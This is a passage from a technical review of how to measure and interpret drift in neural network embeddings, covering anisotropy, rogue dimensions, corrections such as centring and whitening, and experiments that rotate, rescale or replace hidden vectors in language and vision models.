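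Drift measured on one fixed encoder is therefore reproducible, but its size partly depends on a choice of coordinates that the predictions don't determine. How much this matters in large trained models is unclear. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) covers a broad family of models that includes language models trained on next-word prediction. If their embeddings are varied enough, models in this family with identical output probabilities have the same embeddings up to a linear transformation, which need not preserve angles. However, *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) cites evidence that gradient descent often produces spaces in which ordinary angles are meaningful, even though the training objective doesn't require it. Cain's experiment proves that the distortions are possible, but he inserted them by hand,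 so it doesn't show that training produces them. It also used small networks, and the normalisation layers of a transformer would restrict which matrices can cancel out.

### Shared directions and dominant coordinates

In many encoders, even unrelated inputs have embeddings that point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *The False Resonance* (2026) reports cosines of 0.92 to 0.98 between random pairs of recordings in emotion2vec, an encoder for emotion in speech. For random pairs of Reddit comments, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) reports average cosines of 0.924 in the language model DeBERTa and 0.111 in mpnet, an encoder trained to compare sentences.

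A simple model shows how this compresses drift. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a shared vector of length m and an input-specific part of length s, at right angles to it. If the input-specific parts of unrelated inputs are also at right angles to each other, the baseline cosine between unrelated inputs is b = m² / (m² + s²). If a perturbation turns the input-specific part until its cosine with the original is c, the cosine distance of the whole embedding is

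1 − cos(e, e′) = (1 − b)(1 − c).

If two embeddings share a component that makes up a fraction b of each one's squared length, the cosine distance between them is 1 − b times the distance between the remaining parts. In the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), the shared first coordinate gives b = 0.99, so completely reversing the rest gives a cosine distance of only 0.02. This model is idealised, but one real speech encoder gives distances about a thousand times smaller than comparable encoders do.

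The table below applies the formula to baselines from *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026). The third column gives the cosine expected when a perturbation rotates the input-specific part by 60°, so c = 0.5. The last column gives the share of total variance in the coordinate that varies most.

| Encoder | Baseline cosine | Cosine after a 60° turn | Share of largest coordinate |
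| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.954 | 0.977 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.848 | 0.2% |
| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.658 | 0.3% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.509 | 0.4% |

A cosine of 0.98 would indicate a large change in RoBERTa but a very small one in MiniLM. E5-large has a high baseline cosine even though no coordinate dominates its variance, because a vector shared by all embeddings raises every cosine whether or not that vector varies across inputs.

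In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced much of the anisotropy of earlier language models to a few "rogue dimensions". They split the cosine into one term per coordinate, eᵢe′ᵢ / (‖e‖‖e′‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average cosine. Some of these coordinates also largely determined which pairs looked similar. After they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosines explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones.

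Timkey and van Schijndel found that certain coordinates of the final layer, called rogue dimensions, dominated cosine in GPT-2 and XLNet. Setting these coordinates individually to zero barely changed the words the models predicted. Rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In such a model, deleting a full stop could therefore change the cosine more than replacing a word in a way that alters the meaning.

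*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces these outliers to the softmax in attention and finds that they help a model adjust how much attention it pays to different tokens. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) links outlier dimensions to a preference for frequent tokens. The shared vector has a different cause, at least in the vectors a language model stores for its vocabulary. According to research summarised in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026), those vectors spread almost evenly around their own centre, and a component of the Adam training algorithm pushes that centre away from the origin.

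Outliers also occur in vision encoders. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) describes image tokens with very large values in the same few coordinates, which push the cosines between those tokens towards 1. But outlier coordinates do not typically dominate as strongly as they do in GPT-2. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the coordinate with the most variance accounted for about 9% of the total on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models.

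### When rank-based measures do better

Rank correlation replaces each coordinate with its rank within the vector and then correlates the ranks, so the largest value gets the top rank no matter how far it exceeds the others. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 0.9996 but a rank correlation of 0.2.

Parupudi tested when such alternatives to cosine are preferable, using 19 text encoders, 19 measures and seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Each measure's score was the Spearman correlation between its values and the labels. Parupudi called an encoder crowded if one coordinate held more than 1% of its variance. On the nine crowded encoders, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 on average, and using rank correlation as the measure gained 0.053. Measures that sum absolute differences, which give large coordinates less weight than squaring does, also beat cosine.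 On the other ten encoders, the best alternative gained only 0.001.

The way an encoder's embeddings are distributed predicted the gain from using alternatives to cosine similarity better than the encoder's training did. E5-Mistral was trained for cosine comparison, but its embeddings are crowded together and it benefits from the alternatives. Multilingual BERT, a plain language model whose embeddings are not crowded, shows no benefit. Across all 19 encoders, the gain had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of variance in the largest coordinate. Scaling every embedding to length 1 hardly changed the results, so the gain does not come from vector length.

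Parupudi then removed the ten directions of greatest variance. On crowded encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 and the advantage of the alternatives fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions reduced that advantage by only 10%. This is good evidence that the directions of greatest variance cause the problem, although removing them also removes any other information they carry. On the well-spread encoders, removing the top ten directions lowered cosine's score by 0.014, which suggests these directions hold useful information there.

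These results show how well cosine ranks sentence pairs, not how accurately it reflects the size of drift. For E5-large, cosine ranks pairs as well as any alternative, but the encoder's baseline of 0.70 still makes drift look smaller. A constant vector shared by all embeddings raises every cosine while largely preserving the order of pairs. Interpreting a single cosine therefore requires knowing the encoder's baseline as well as checking for a dominant coordinate.

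### What the corrections discard

Different ways of correcting an encoder's cosines can give opposite results. Suppose an encoder outputs two coordinates that, over many clean inputs, are uncorrelated and have means of 9 and 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

| Measure | Clean vector | Perturbed vector | Similarity | What it discards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw cosine | (10, 1) | (10, −1) | 0.98 | Vector length |
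| Centred | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | The average embedding |
| Standardised | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | −0.88 | Also each coordinate's spread |
| Whitened | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, −2) | −0.88 | Also correlations between coordinates |
| Rank correlation | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | The sizes of all values |

Centring removes the shared vector by subtracting the average embedding μ from both embeddings before taking the cosine. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), centring reduced the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in a small language model and from 0.298 to −0.001 in DINOv2. But the centred cosine is sensitive for inputs close to the average, because their centred vectors are short and a small change can rotate them by a large angle. For example, if the average is (10, 0), the vectors (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a raw cosine of 0.9998 and a centred cosine of −1. L2 distance avoids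 this problem because subtracting the same vector from both embeddings leaves their difference unchanged.

Centring also fails to remove some unwanted influences, such as that of text length. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths and measured the average cosine among them. Under DeBERTa, it rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. After centring, it was 0.337 at 10 words, 0.026 at 40 and 0.321 at 150. In a separate check on a well-known experiment, centring the vectors and then rescaling them to length 1 could reverse a real effect. Liu and Shu instead use uncentred vectors and compare texts of similar length. Drift studies that delete words may need a similar control, since deletion changes a text's length as well as its content.

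Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. This cancels the matrix D of Steck and colleagues, because rescaling a coordinate rescales its standard deviation by the same factor. Timkey and van Schijndel found that standardising brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer of four language models. Centring alone did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also had very high variance.

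Whitening transforms the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance and none correlate. If an invertible matrix has multiplied the embeddings, whitening undoes its effect except for a rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged. This resolves the ambiguity that Cain describes. However, directions in which inputs hardly differ then count as much as those in which they differ most. In Cain's network for handwritten digits, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening magnifies a change in the direction with the smallest variance about 49 times as much as one in the direction with the largest. If the low-variance directions contain mostly noise, whitening amplifies it. Whitening also needs many clean inputs, because 768-dimensional embeddings have almost 300,000 variances and covariances to estimate.

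*Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (Ren, Sun and Liang, 2025) compared mild and strong corrections on five models built to produce text embeddings. Removing only the direction of the average embedding changed task scores by between −0.05 and +0.69 percentage points. Full whitening lowered the scores of all five models by 0.64 to 5.18 points. These results are compatible with the benefit Timkey and van Schijndel found from standardising, since they studied plain language models with much stronger outliers.

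Rank correlation can be computed from the two vectors alone, but it stays the same under any change, however large, that preserves the order of the coordinate values. It also depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating all the embeddings of a CLIP-like model would change its rank correlations but not its cosines or predictions.

The readout still uses the original coordinates, including any dominant ones, regardless of the correction. A corrected cosine therefore describes how unusual a change is relative to the spread of normal inputs, not whether the change will cause errors.

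### Tracing a fall in cosine to particular axes

Because cosine is a sum over coordinates, it is possible to ask which of them account for a fall. Raw coordinates rarely have a clear meaning, so Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, first look for more interpretable axes. They centre and whiten the embeddings, then use independent component analysis (ICA) to find the rotation that makes the coordinates as statistically independent as possible. After scaling each vector to length 1, they multiply matching coordinates. These products add up to the cosine:

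cos(e, e′) = ŝ₁ŝ′₁ + … + ŝ_dŝ′_d,

where ŝ and ŝ′ are the transformed vectors. To name an axis, they look at the words with the highest values on it.

In GloVe, a set of 300-dimensional word embeddings, the whitened embeddings of "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.485, which is the sum of the contributions from each axis. An axis for the spectrum contributes 0.296 (0.535 × 0.554), and an axis for chemistry contributes 0.030. Principal component analysis gives the same total but spreads it over many axes with no obvious meaning. Because this method breaks down the cosine of the whitened embeddings, it cannot directly explain a fall in the cosine of the original ones.

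Yamagiwa and colleagues compare words, but the same sum of per-axis products applies to a clean and a perturbed input. The products alone can be misleading, though. Suppose the clean vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and a perturbation adds 1 to the third coordinate. Scaled to length 1, the result is (0.57, 0.42, 0.71), and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71. The products for the first two axes fall by 0.19 and 0.11, while the third stays at 0, so the whole fall seems to come from the two axes that the perturbation did not change before scaling. For vectors of length 1, the cosine distance also equals half the squared L2 distance, and splitting that by axis mostly avoids the problem. Each axis contributes half its squared difference, and the third axis accounts for 0.25 of the total 0.29.

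ICA may also help compare encoders. Yamagiwa and colleagues applied it separately to GloVe and four language models and matched more than 100 axes with common meanings across all five. A researcher could use these axes to check whether a typing error weakens the same kind of meaning in each model, which is impossible with raw coordinates. But someone still has to interpret each axis from its top words, and some axes have no clear interpretation.

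## Experiments that change the embedding directly

Blurring a photograph or misspelling a word can change both the direction and the length of an embedding, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an error. Some researchers therefore leave the input alone and alter the vector inside the network, then run the remaining layers and compare the output with the original one. They can change the vector's direction and length separately, or move it the same distance in two different directions. In most of these experiments, the vector belongs to one token in a middle layer of a language model, and all the later layers together act as the readout.

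### Rotations and rescalings of equal size

A fair comparison of turning and lengthening needs a common measure of size, and Vardhan and Teja use L2 distance. To move a vector h by a distance δ along its own line, they multiply it by

α = 1 ± δ / ‖h‖,

choosing the sign at random. To move it equally far without changing its length, they rotate it towards a random direction at right angles to h, by the angle θ for which

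cos θ = 1 − δ² / (2‖h‖²).

Their main model was Pythia-410M, a small open language model with 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates per vector. They altered the vectors of all tokens at each of layers 8 to 15, where a typical vector has a length of 15 to 25. They then measured the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token, on 281 Wikipedia sentences. They also tested grammar on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Without alteration, the loss was 4.107 and the grammar accuracy was 89.5%.

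In the table below, the cosines are for a vector of length 20, and the last two columns give the fall in accuracy in percentage points.

| δ | Cosine after one rotation | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Accuracy lost, rescaling | Accuracy lost, rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.368 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.042 | 0.983 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 20.4 | 1.6 |
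| 10 | 0.875 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 33.5 | 12.4 |
| 15 | 0.719 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 36.0 | 22.1 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 5.433 | 7.750 | – | – |

Rotation raised the loss far more than rescaling did, 42.9 times as much at the smallest displacement. Rotations with a cosine of 0.999, repeated over eight layers, lowered the typical probability of the correct token by about 30%. Rescaling did more harm to grammar, lowering the score by 20.4 points at δ = 5, compared with 1.6 for rotation. Cosine similarity falls under rotation but stays at 1 under a positive rescaling, so ranking the two changes by cosine similarity would match their effect on loss but not on grammar.

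Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate functions. They found that words deeper in a sentence's grammatical structure tend to have longer vectors. Rescaling reduced the correlation between depth and length from 0.142 to 0.036, while rotation reduced it only to 0.126. But a correlation of 0.142 accounts for 2% of the variance in length, which seems too little to explain a fall of 20 points.

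Part of the contrast may come from the tests themselves. A grammar pair only shows which of two nearly identical sentences is more probable, so it does not detect damage that lowers both probabilities equally. If the experiment also chooses at random, separately for each sentence in a pair, whether to lengthen or shorten the vectors, it could lengthen one sentence's vectors and shorten the other's, which would make the two probabilities harder to compare.

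The largest displacement, δ = 20, does not isolate length because it can also reverse a vector's direction. For a vector of length 15, the shrinking branch gives α = −0.33. Vardhan and Teja state that δ must be smaller than the vector's length and that their experiments satisfy this, but their vectors have lengths of 15 to 25, so δ = 20 breaks this condition for some of them.

### How the damage spreads through the layers

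The rotations and rescalings are matched in size at each step, but the steps accumulate. At δ = 5, the rotated vectors were 35.9 away from the clean ones by layer 15, and the rescaled vectors were 12.7 away. If the eight steps were independent and the network passed them on unchanged, a vector of length 20 would end up about 13 away under rotation and 11 away under rescaling. The layers in between therefore seem to have amplified the rotations much more than the rescalings. By the final layer, the distances were 123.8 and 38.9. So the greater loss under rotation reflects both the kind of change and its larger size at the output.

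To trace the damage, Vardhan and Teja stored the outputs of the attention mechanism from an unaltered run and inserted them into the altered run. This recovered 28.4% of the loss caused by rotation and 15.2% of the loss caused by rescaling. Inserting stored outputs of layer normalisation instead recovered 13.7% and 29.9%, respectively. They infer that rotation does its damage largely through attention, and rescaling partly through normalisation.

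That inference is shaky because the two repairs overlap. Attention in Pythia takes its input from layer normalisation, so restoring clean normalised vectors should restore clean attention outputs too. This broader repair should therefore recover at least as much of the damage from rotation as repairing attention alone, but it recovered half as much. Both repairs left most of the damage in place. When every update in layers 8 to 15 receives clean inputs, the remaining damage must come from the altered running vector and its effect on later layers.

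The results for loss extend to some other models. At δ = 2, rotation raised the loss 23.2 times as much as rescaling in Pythia-410M, 56.8 times as much in Pythia-1.4B and 32.7 times as much in OPT-1.3B, a model from another family. In TinyLlama-1.1B, however, rescaling did about five times as much damage as rotation at small displacements. Vardhan and Teja suspect this is because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, while the other models use standard layer normalisation. One model is not enough to establish this, since TinyLlama also differs in its training and other parts of its design. RMSNorm discards length just as layer normalisation does, so it is not obvious why length should matter more in TinyLlama. A displacement of 2 is also a larger relative change in a model with shorter vectors. The grammar result comes from only one kind of agreement in Pythia-410M.

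### Equal turns in different directions

Vardhan and Teja rotate towards random directions, but the effect of a rotation also depends on its direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the last token's vector in layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, kept its length constant, and measured how far the vector in the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, but beyond some angle the effect rose steeply. When they measured the effect on the model's predictions instead, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least sensitive ones. Two rotations with the same cosine, norm ratio and L2 distance can therefore affect the model's predictions very differently.

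The sensitive directions included some that correspond to recognisable concepts. To find a direction for gender, for example, they averaged the differences between the vectors for sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then asked whether a mixture of two concepts has as much effect as either one alone. Let α₁ and α₂ be the angles at which rotations towards each concept reach a set level of effect, and let φ describe the mixture, from 0° for only the first concept to 90° for only the second. They fitted the angle α needed for the mixture with

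(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, mixtures are as effective as pure concepts once the axes are scaled for sensitivity. A higher p means mixtures need a larger rotation for the same effect. The average p was 2.42 for pairs of concepts and 2.03 for pairs of random directions. The concept result also held in five other language models, which is good evidence that networks respond differently to concept directions than to random ones. The difference is small, though. At p = 2.42, an even mixture of two equally sensitive concepts needs an angle whose sine is only 6% larger than for a pure concept.

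Random directions can also make a network look more robust to realistic changes than it is. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of equal length to the activity in layer 6 of a small version of GPT-2, over about two million tokens. Uniformly random directions changed the predictions less than differences between two of the model's own vectors did. Moving a vector towards that of another text changed the predictions even more. This move also subtracts some of the original vector, and they suggest that the subtraction causes much of the effect. A real perturbation that removes content may therefore do more harm than random noise of the same length.

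The direction of a change to the vector also matters when correcting wrong answers. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that the language model Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly in at least one of six prepared rewordings. For 72 failures, they moved the final token's vector in layer 54 halfway back to its value for the original question. This restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases. Steps of the same length in random directions restored it in 2.8% of cases, and random steps at right angles to the path back restored it in 1.6%. The average margin between the correct option's score and that of its closest rival rose by 2.15 with steps towards the original vector and by 0.01 with random steps.

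### Distortions trained to be harmless

If some directions are especially damaging, others should tolerate large changes. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to find these tolerant directions in image features. They call the result FeatJND, after the just noticeable difference, which in psychology is the smallest change that a person can perceive. In FeatJND, the part of the vision system that uses the features takes the place of the person.

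Let f be the features of an image and G(f) the distortion that the trained network proposes for them. Training maximises

M(G(f)) − λ D(f + G(f), f),

where M is the L2 length of the distortion, D measures how much the system's output changes, and λ sets the balance between the two. For image classification, D is a divergence between the class probabilities before and after the distortion. For object detection it compares the predicted classes and boxes, and for segmentation also the predicted outlines of objects. The vision system itself stays fixed. Once trained, the network predicts a distortion from the features alone, without labels.

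Zhao and colleagues tested three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50) and three transformers (Swin-T, Swin-S and Swin-B) as image classifiers on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For detection and segmentation on COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, they tested six more systems, built on ResNet-50, two sizes of Swin and three sizes of another transformer, PVTv2. They compared the learned distortions with independent Gaussian noise that produced the same relative L2 change. With every backbone, the learned distortions left accuracy on ImageNet and detection and segmentation scores on COCO higher than the noise did. Distortions with the same relative L2 change can therefore differ in how much harm they do, even though this measure registers changes in both direction and length.

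When Zhao and colleagues plotted ImageNet accuracy against cosine similarity instead of relative L2 change, the curves for learned distortions and Gaussian noise nearly coincided for the stronger classifiers. A measure that predicts harm should behave this way, giving the same value to distortions that do the same damage. Zhao and colleagues instead count the result against cosine similarity, because it fails to separate the two kinds of distortion.

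Where accuracy is below its ceiling, the two plots imply that the learned distortions changed the direction of the features less than noise of equal L2 size did, so more of their L2 size came from a change in length. These classifiers average the features over the image and then apply a linear readout, which often predicts the same class when the features grow longer. Cosine similarity may therefore track the loss of accuracy better than L2 distance does in this case. The evidence is limited because accuracy was at its ceiling over most of the range of cosines, and any two curves would coincide there. Averaging over the image probably helps to explain the high ceiling, since it cancels much of the noise that varies independently across locations.

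Zhao and colleagues also used the learned distortions to decide how coarsely to round the features at each place in an image. For comparison, they shuffled the same rounding steps among places. At one noise setting, Swin-B's accuracy on ImageNet was 77.6% with the learned allocation and 47.1% with the shuffled one. At another setting, Swin-T's detection scores were 41.2 and 23.4, respectively.

These gaps probably overstate the benefit of choosing the right places. The calculation used to match the noise levels assumes that rounding with a step Δ causes a typical error of Δ/√12, which is wrong when the step is much larger than the value. For example, rounding 0.5 in steps of 4 gives 0, an error of 0.5, but the formula gives 1.15. The learned method tends to assign large steps to places with small values, because it divides the tolerated distortion by the size of the features. Its actual error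 may therefore be smaller than the shuffled version's. The comparison with Gaussian noise is more reliable because it matches the measured distortion.

### Noise on the embeddings of a safety classifier

A small change to an embedding can do great damage if it falls along a readout's weights, but showing this requires measuring the change correctly. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that detect toxic comments from a language model's embeddings. They altered the embeddings and kept the classifier fixed. They intended this "drift" to simulate updates to the language model, but the method also directly tests how a fixed readout responds to changed embeddings.

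They took 10,000 comments from news sites, half of them toxic, and embedded them with two Qwen models. They scaled each embedding to length 1 and trained a logistic regression, which converts a linear score to a probability. They then added noise with a standard deviation of σ to every coordinate of the test embeddings and scaled them back to length 1. They report that at σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. They attribute these confident errors to noise that can flip the sign of a score without making it smaller, because logistic regression converts any large score to a probability near 0 or 1. A system that monitors only average confidence could therefore miss the failure.

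Sahoo and colleagues describe σ = 0.02 as an angular drift of about 1° and as 2% of the embedding's norm. For the Gaussian noise they define, both figures are far too low. Because σ applies to each coordinate, the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of dimensions d:

‖ε‖ ≈ σ√d.

For their embeddings of 896 and 1,024 dimensions, this gives noise lengths of 0.60 and 0.64, compared with an embedding length of 1. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so the angle between the original and noisy embeddings is arctan(0.60) = 31° or arctan(0.64) = 33°. The corresponding cosines are 0.86 and 0.84, and scaling the noisy embedding back to length 1 does not change them. The paper's signal-to-noise calculation includes the squared length of this noise, dσ² = 0.36.

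An angle of about 1° does fit a second kind of drift in the study, which adds the same vector of length 0.02 to every embedding. A third kind rotates the embeddings by 1.8° at σ = 0.02. Sahoo and colleagues report that all three kinds reduced AUC to roughly 46% to 52% at their maximum strength. This is hard to reconcile with the second kind, because adding the same vector to every embedding changes every linear score by almost the same amount, which should leave AUC almost unchanged, as in Varshney's demonstration.

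The abrupt fall in AUC under Gaussian noise is also puzzling. In the study, AUC fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01 and reached chance at σ = 0.028. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, noise that lowers AUC from 0.85 to 0.80 at σ = 0.01 should lower it only to about 0.68 at σ = 0.028. Something else may have contributed, such as a difference in how the clean and altered embeddings were prepared. The study illustrates how a classifier can make wrong predictions with high confidence, but it doesn't show that turning the embedding by 1° is enough to cause them.

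### Replacing a vector altogether

The most drastic intervention discards the original vector. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) did this to find out whether language models can solve mathematics problems that they fail under ordinary sampling. They replaced the vector of the prompt's last token at layer 26 of Qwen-2.5-3B with either a random vector of the same length or a zero vector. They averaged the resulting changes over up to 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

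| Replacement | Reported cosine | Norm ratio | L2 distance | Relative L2 change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random vector | 0.001 | 1 | 121.8 | 1.41 |
| Zero vector | 0.000 | 0 | 86.2 | 1 |

Cosine similarity does not distinguish between replacing the clean vector with zeros and replacing it with a random vector of equal length, but L2 distance does. The zero vector is 86.2 away on average, which is the clean vector's average length. A random vector of equal length at right angles to the clean vector is √2 times as far away, or 121.9.

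The cosine with a zero vector is undefined because the formula divides by the vector's length. Software often adds a tiny constant to the denominator and returns 0, which makes the zero vector look perpendicular to the other vector when it actually has no direction. The norm ratio, which is 0 in this case, avoids this confusion.

The two replacements also affected the answers differently. On 1,000 GSM8K problems, each turned some wrong answers into right ones, but only 32% of the problems corrected by at least one replacement were corrected by both. The averages in the table exclude four runs with the random vector, in which the distance from the clean vector grew to between 10,000 and 100,000 in later layers. The distance did not grow this large in any run with the zero vector.

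In the remaining runs, the change persisted to the final layer, where the cosine with the clean run was only 0.001 for the random vector and 0.017 for the zero vector. By contrast, *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) reports that when a vector was added to a language model's activity instead of replacing it, the cosine with the clean run returned towards 1 over the following layers. Whether a change persists probably depends on its size, its direction and the model. A cosine taken at the point of intervention can therefore differ greatly from one taken near the output.

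### Whether real inputs cause such changes

These experiments can show that changing a vector changes the output, but not that any real perturbation of the input would produce that vector. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined three common ways of intervening on a network and found that all of them pushed vectors outside the range that ordinary inputs produce.

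Even copying values between natural vectors can produce an unnatural one. Suppose natural vectors fill a disc of radius 5 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (5, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which has length 7.1 and lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues explain that such a departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. For example, shifting a vector perpendicular to a linear readout's weights doesn't change the readout's output. But an unnatural vector may also activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave inactive. The output can then look as expected for the wrong reason, or the network can fail in a way it never would in normal use.

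Comparing the altered vectors with natural variation is a partial safeguard. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports cosines above 0.99 and norm ratios of 0.91 to 1.10 for its interventions on the language model Gemma 3. For natural pairs of vectors at the same positions, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine and from 0.90 to 1.11 for norm ratio. The interventions' norm ratios fit within the natural range, but a cosine above 0.99 can still fall below 0.997. A vector within both ranges may also have moved in a direction that natural inputs never take, because the cosine and norm ratio do not identify that direction.

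A real perturbation also changes more than one vector, so altering a single vector may miss much of what a rewording does. Hu and colleagues took 187 failures on reworded questions and replaced the final token's vector with its clean value, leaving the vectors at the other positions unchanged. This corrected 80.7% of the answers, but the rest stayed wrong.

The rescalings in Pythia may be especially unlike natural drift. At δ = 5, they lengthen or shorten a vector of length 20 by 25%, for every token at eight successive layers. David, Fomin and LeVi found that typing errors barely changed the lengths of the vectors they studied, so mistyping a sentence may never cause the harm to grammar that rescaling did.

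## Measurements of vector length under perturbation

Researchers measure how much real perturbations change an embedding's length by comparing its norm before and after they perturb the input. The change is easy to measure but harder to interpret, because some training methods tie the norm to a property of the input and others do not constrain it.

### Measures of length in practice

The signed norm change, ‖e′‖ − ‖e‖, shows whether a perturbation lengthened or shortened an embedding and by how much, in the encoder's own units. The norm ratio also shows this and can be compared across encoders. Some studies drop the sign and report the norm gap, |‖e′‖ − ‖e‖|.

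| Measure | Mixes direction with length? | What it adds to cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signed norm change | No | Whether the vector grew or shrank, and by how much |
| Norm ratio | No | The same, relative to the clean length |
| Norm gap | No | The size of the change in length, without its sign |
| L2 distance | Yes | The total displacement |
| Relative L2 change | Yes | The total displacement relative to the clean length |

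For a single input, the cosine and the norm ratio together determine the relative L2 change, but their averages over many inputs don't determine its average. Averages can also hide changes in length. If all clean embeddings have length 10, and blur lengthens half of them by 2 and shortens the rest by 2, the average signed change is 0 but the average norm gap is 2. Averaging ratios can suggest a general lengthening when one embedding doubles in length and another halves, because 2 and 0.5 average to 1.25. The logarithms of those ratios average to 0, and their spread shows that the lengths changed.

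A single score that combines direction and length cannot show which of the two changed. *Magnitude Matters* (Parupudi, 2026) proposes two such scores, including overlap similarity, which divides e · e′ by ‖e‖² + ‖e′‖² − |e · e′|. Overlap similarity is 2/3 both when a vector doubles in length and when it turns by about 37° at constant length. The new scores had lower squared error than cosine on sentence pairs for paraphrase and inference, but no significant gain on STS-B and SICK, two benchmarks of sentence similarity. Some of the gain may be unrelated to length, because one of the four encoders, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, outputs vectors of length 1 by default, and for these overlap similarity is a nonlinear function of the cosine alone.

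### A shift shared by corrupted images

Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, measured the direction and length of embeddings of corrupted photographs separately. They used ViT-Base, an image classifier with 768-dimensional embeddings, and took each embedding from just before the linear layer that assigns a class. The images came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and reduced contrast, to ordinary photographs.

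They split each corrupted embedding into four parts:

e′ = e + Δ_all + Δ_class + δ.

Δ_all is the difference between the average corrupted embedding and the average clean one, Δ_class is the additional shift for the image's class, and δ is the remaining shift for that image. For 50,000 images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, these shifts were subtracted in turn from the corrupted embedding, and the result was compared with the clean embedding.

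| Subtracted from the corrupted embedding | Average cosine with the clean one | Average norm gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −0.44 | 4.33 |
| Shift of all images | 0.51 | 3.65 |
| Shift of all images and shift of the class | 0.64 | 5.47 |
| Average corrupted embedding | 0.49 | 3.64 |

Murphy and colleagues label the last column "L2 Diff.", but they define it as the norm gap, so it leaves out changes of direction. The shift that all images share accounts for much of the fall in cosine but only about 16% of the norm gap. Subtracting the class shift as well brings the direction closer to that of the clean embedding but moves the length further from the clean length, so reporting only the cosine would make this look like an improvement. The gap has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the noise lengthened or shortened the embeddings. Judging whether 4.33 is large also requires the average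 clean norm.

The last row of the table is the basis of their method, NEO, which subtracts the running average of the corrupted embeddings before classification. NEO needs no clean images because the average clean embedding of this classifier is close to zero. Murphy and colleagues derive this assumption from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in training, in which the embeddings of each class gather around a centre and the centres spread evenly around the overall average. The near-identical cosines of 0.51 and 0.49 support the assumption for this classifier. The assumption would fail for encoders such as GPT-2, whose embeddings share a large common vector. Subtracting the corrupted average would remove that vector from the corrupted embedding but leave it in the clean one, so a fair comparison would have to centre both.

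Several results suggest that the shift is largely common to all images. Estimating it from 50 images of one class raised accuracy on the other 999 classes by more than 3%. Using just one image still gave a gain of 1.5%. The average embeddings for different kinds of noise also pointed in similar directions, as did those for different kinds of blur.

The evidence that the shift is concentrated in a few dimensions is weaker. For each image, Murphy and colleagues found the coordinate that changed most. Under reduced contrast, a set of fewer than 20 of the 768 coordinates included this coordinate in 95% of images. Under every corruption, a set of fewer than 50 included it in 80%. But the coordinate that changes most may contribute little to the total change. If one coordinate changed by 2 in every image and the other 767 changed by 1, the first would always rank highest but contribute only 0.5%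 of the squared distance. A coordinate that varies widely among clean images would also tend to rank high, even without a shared shift.

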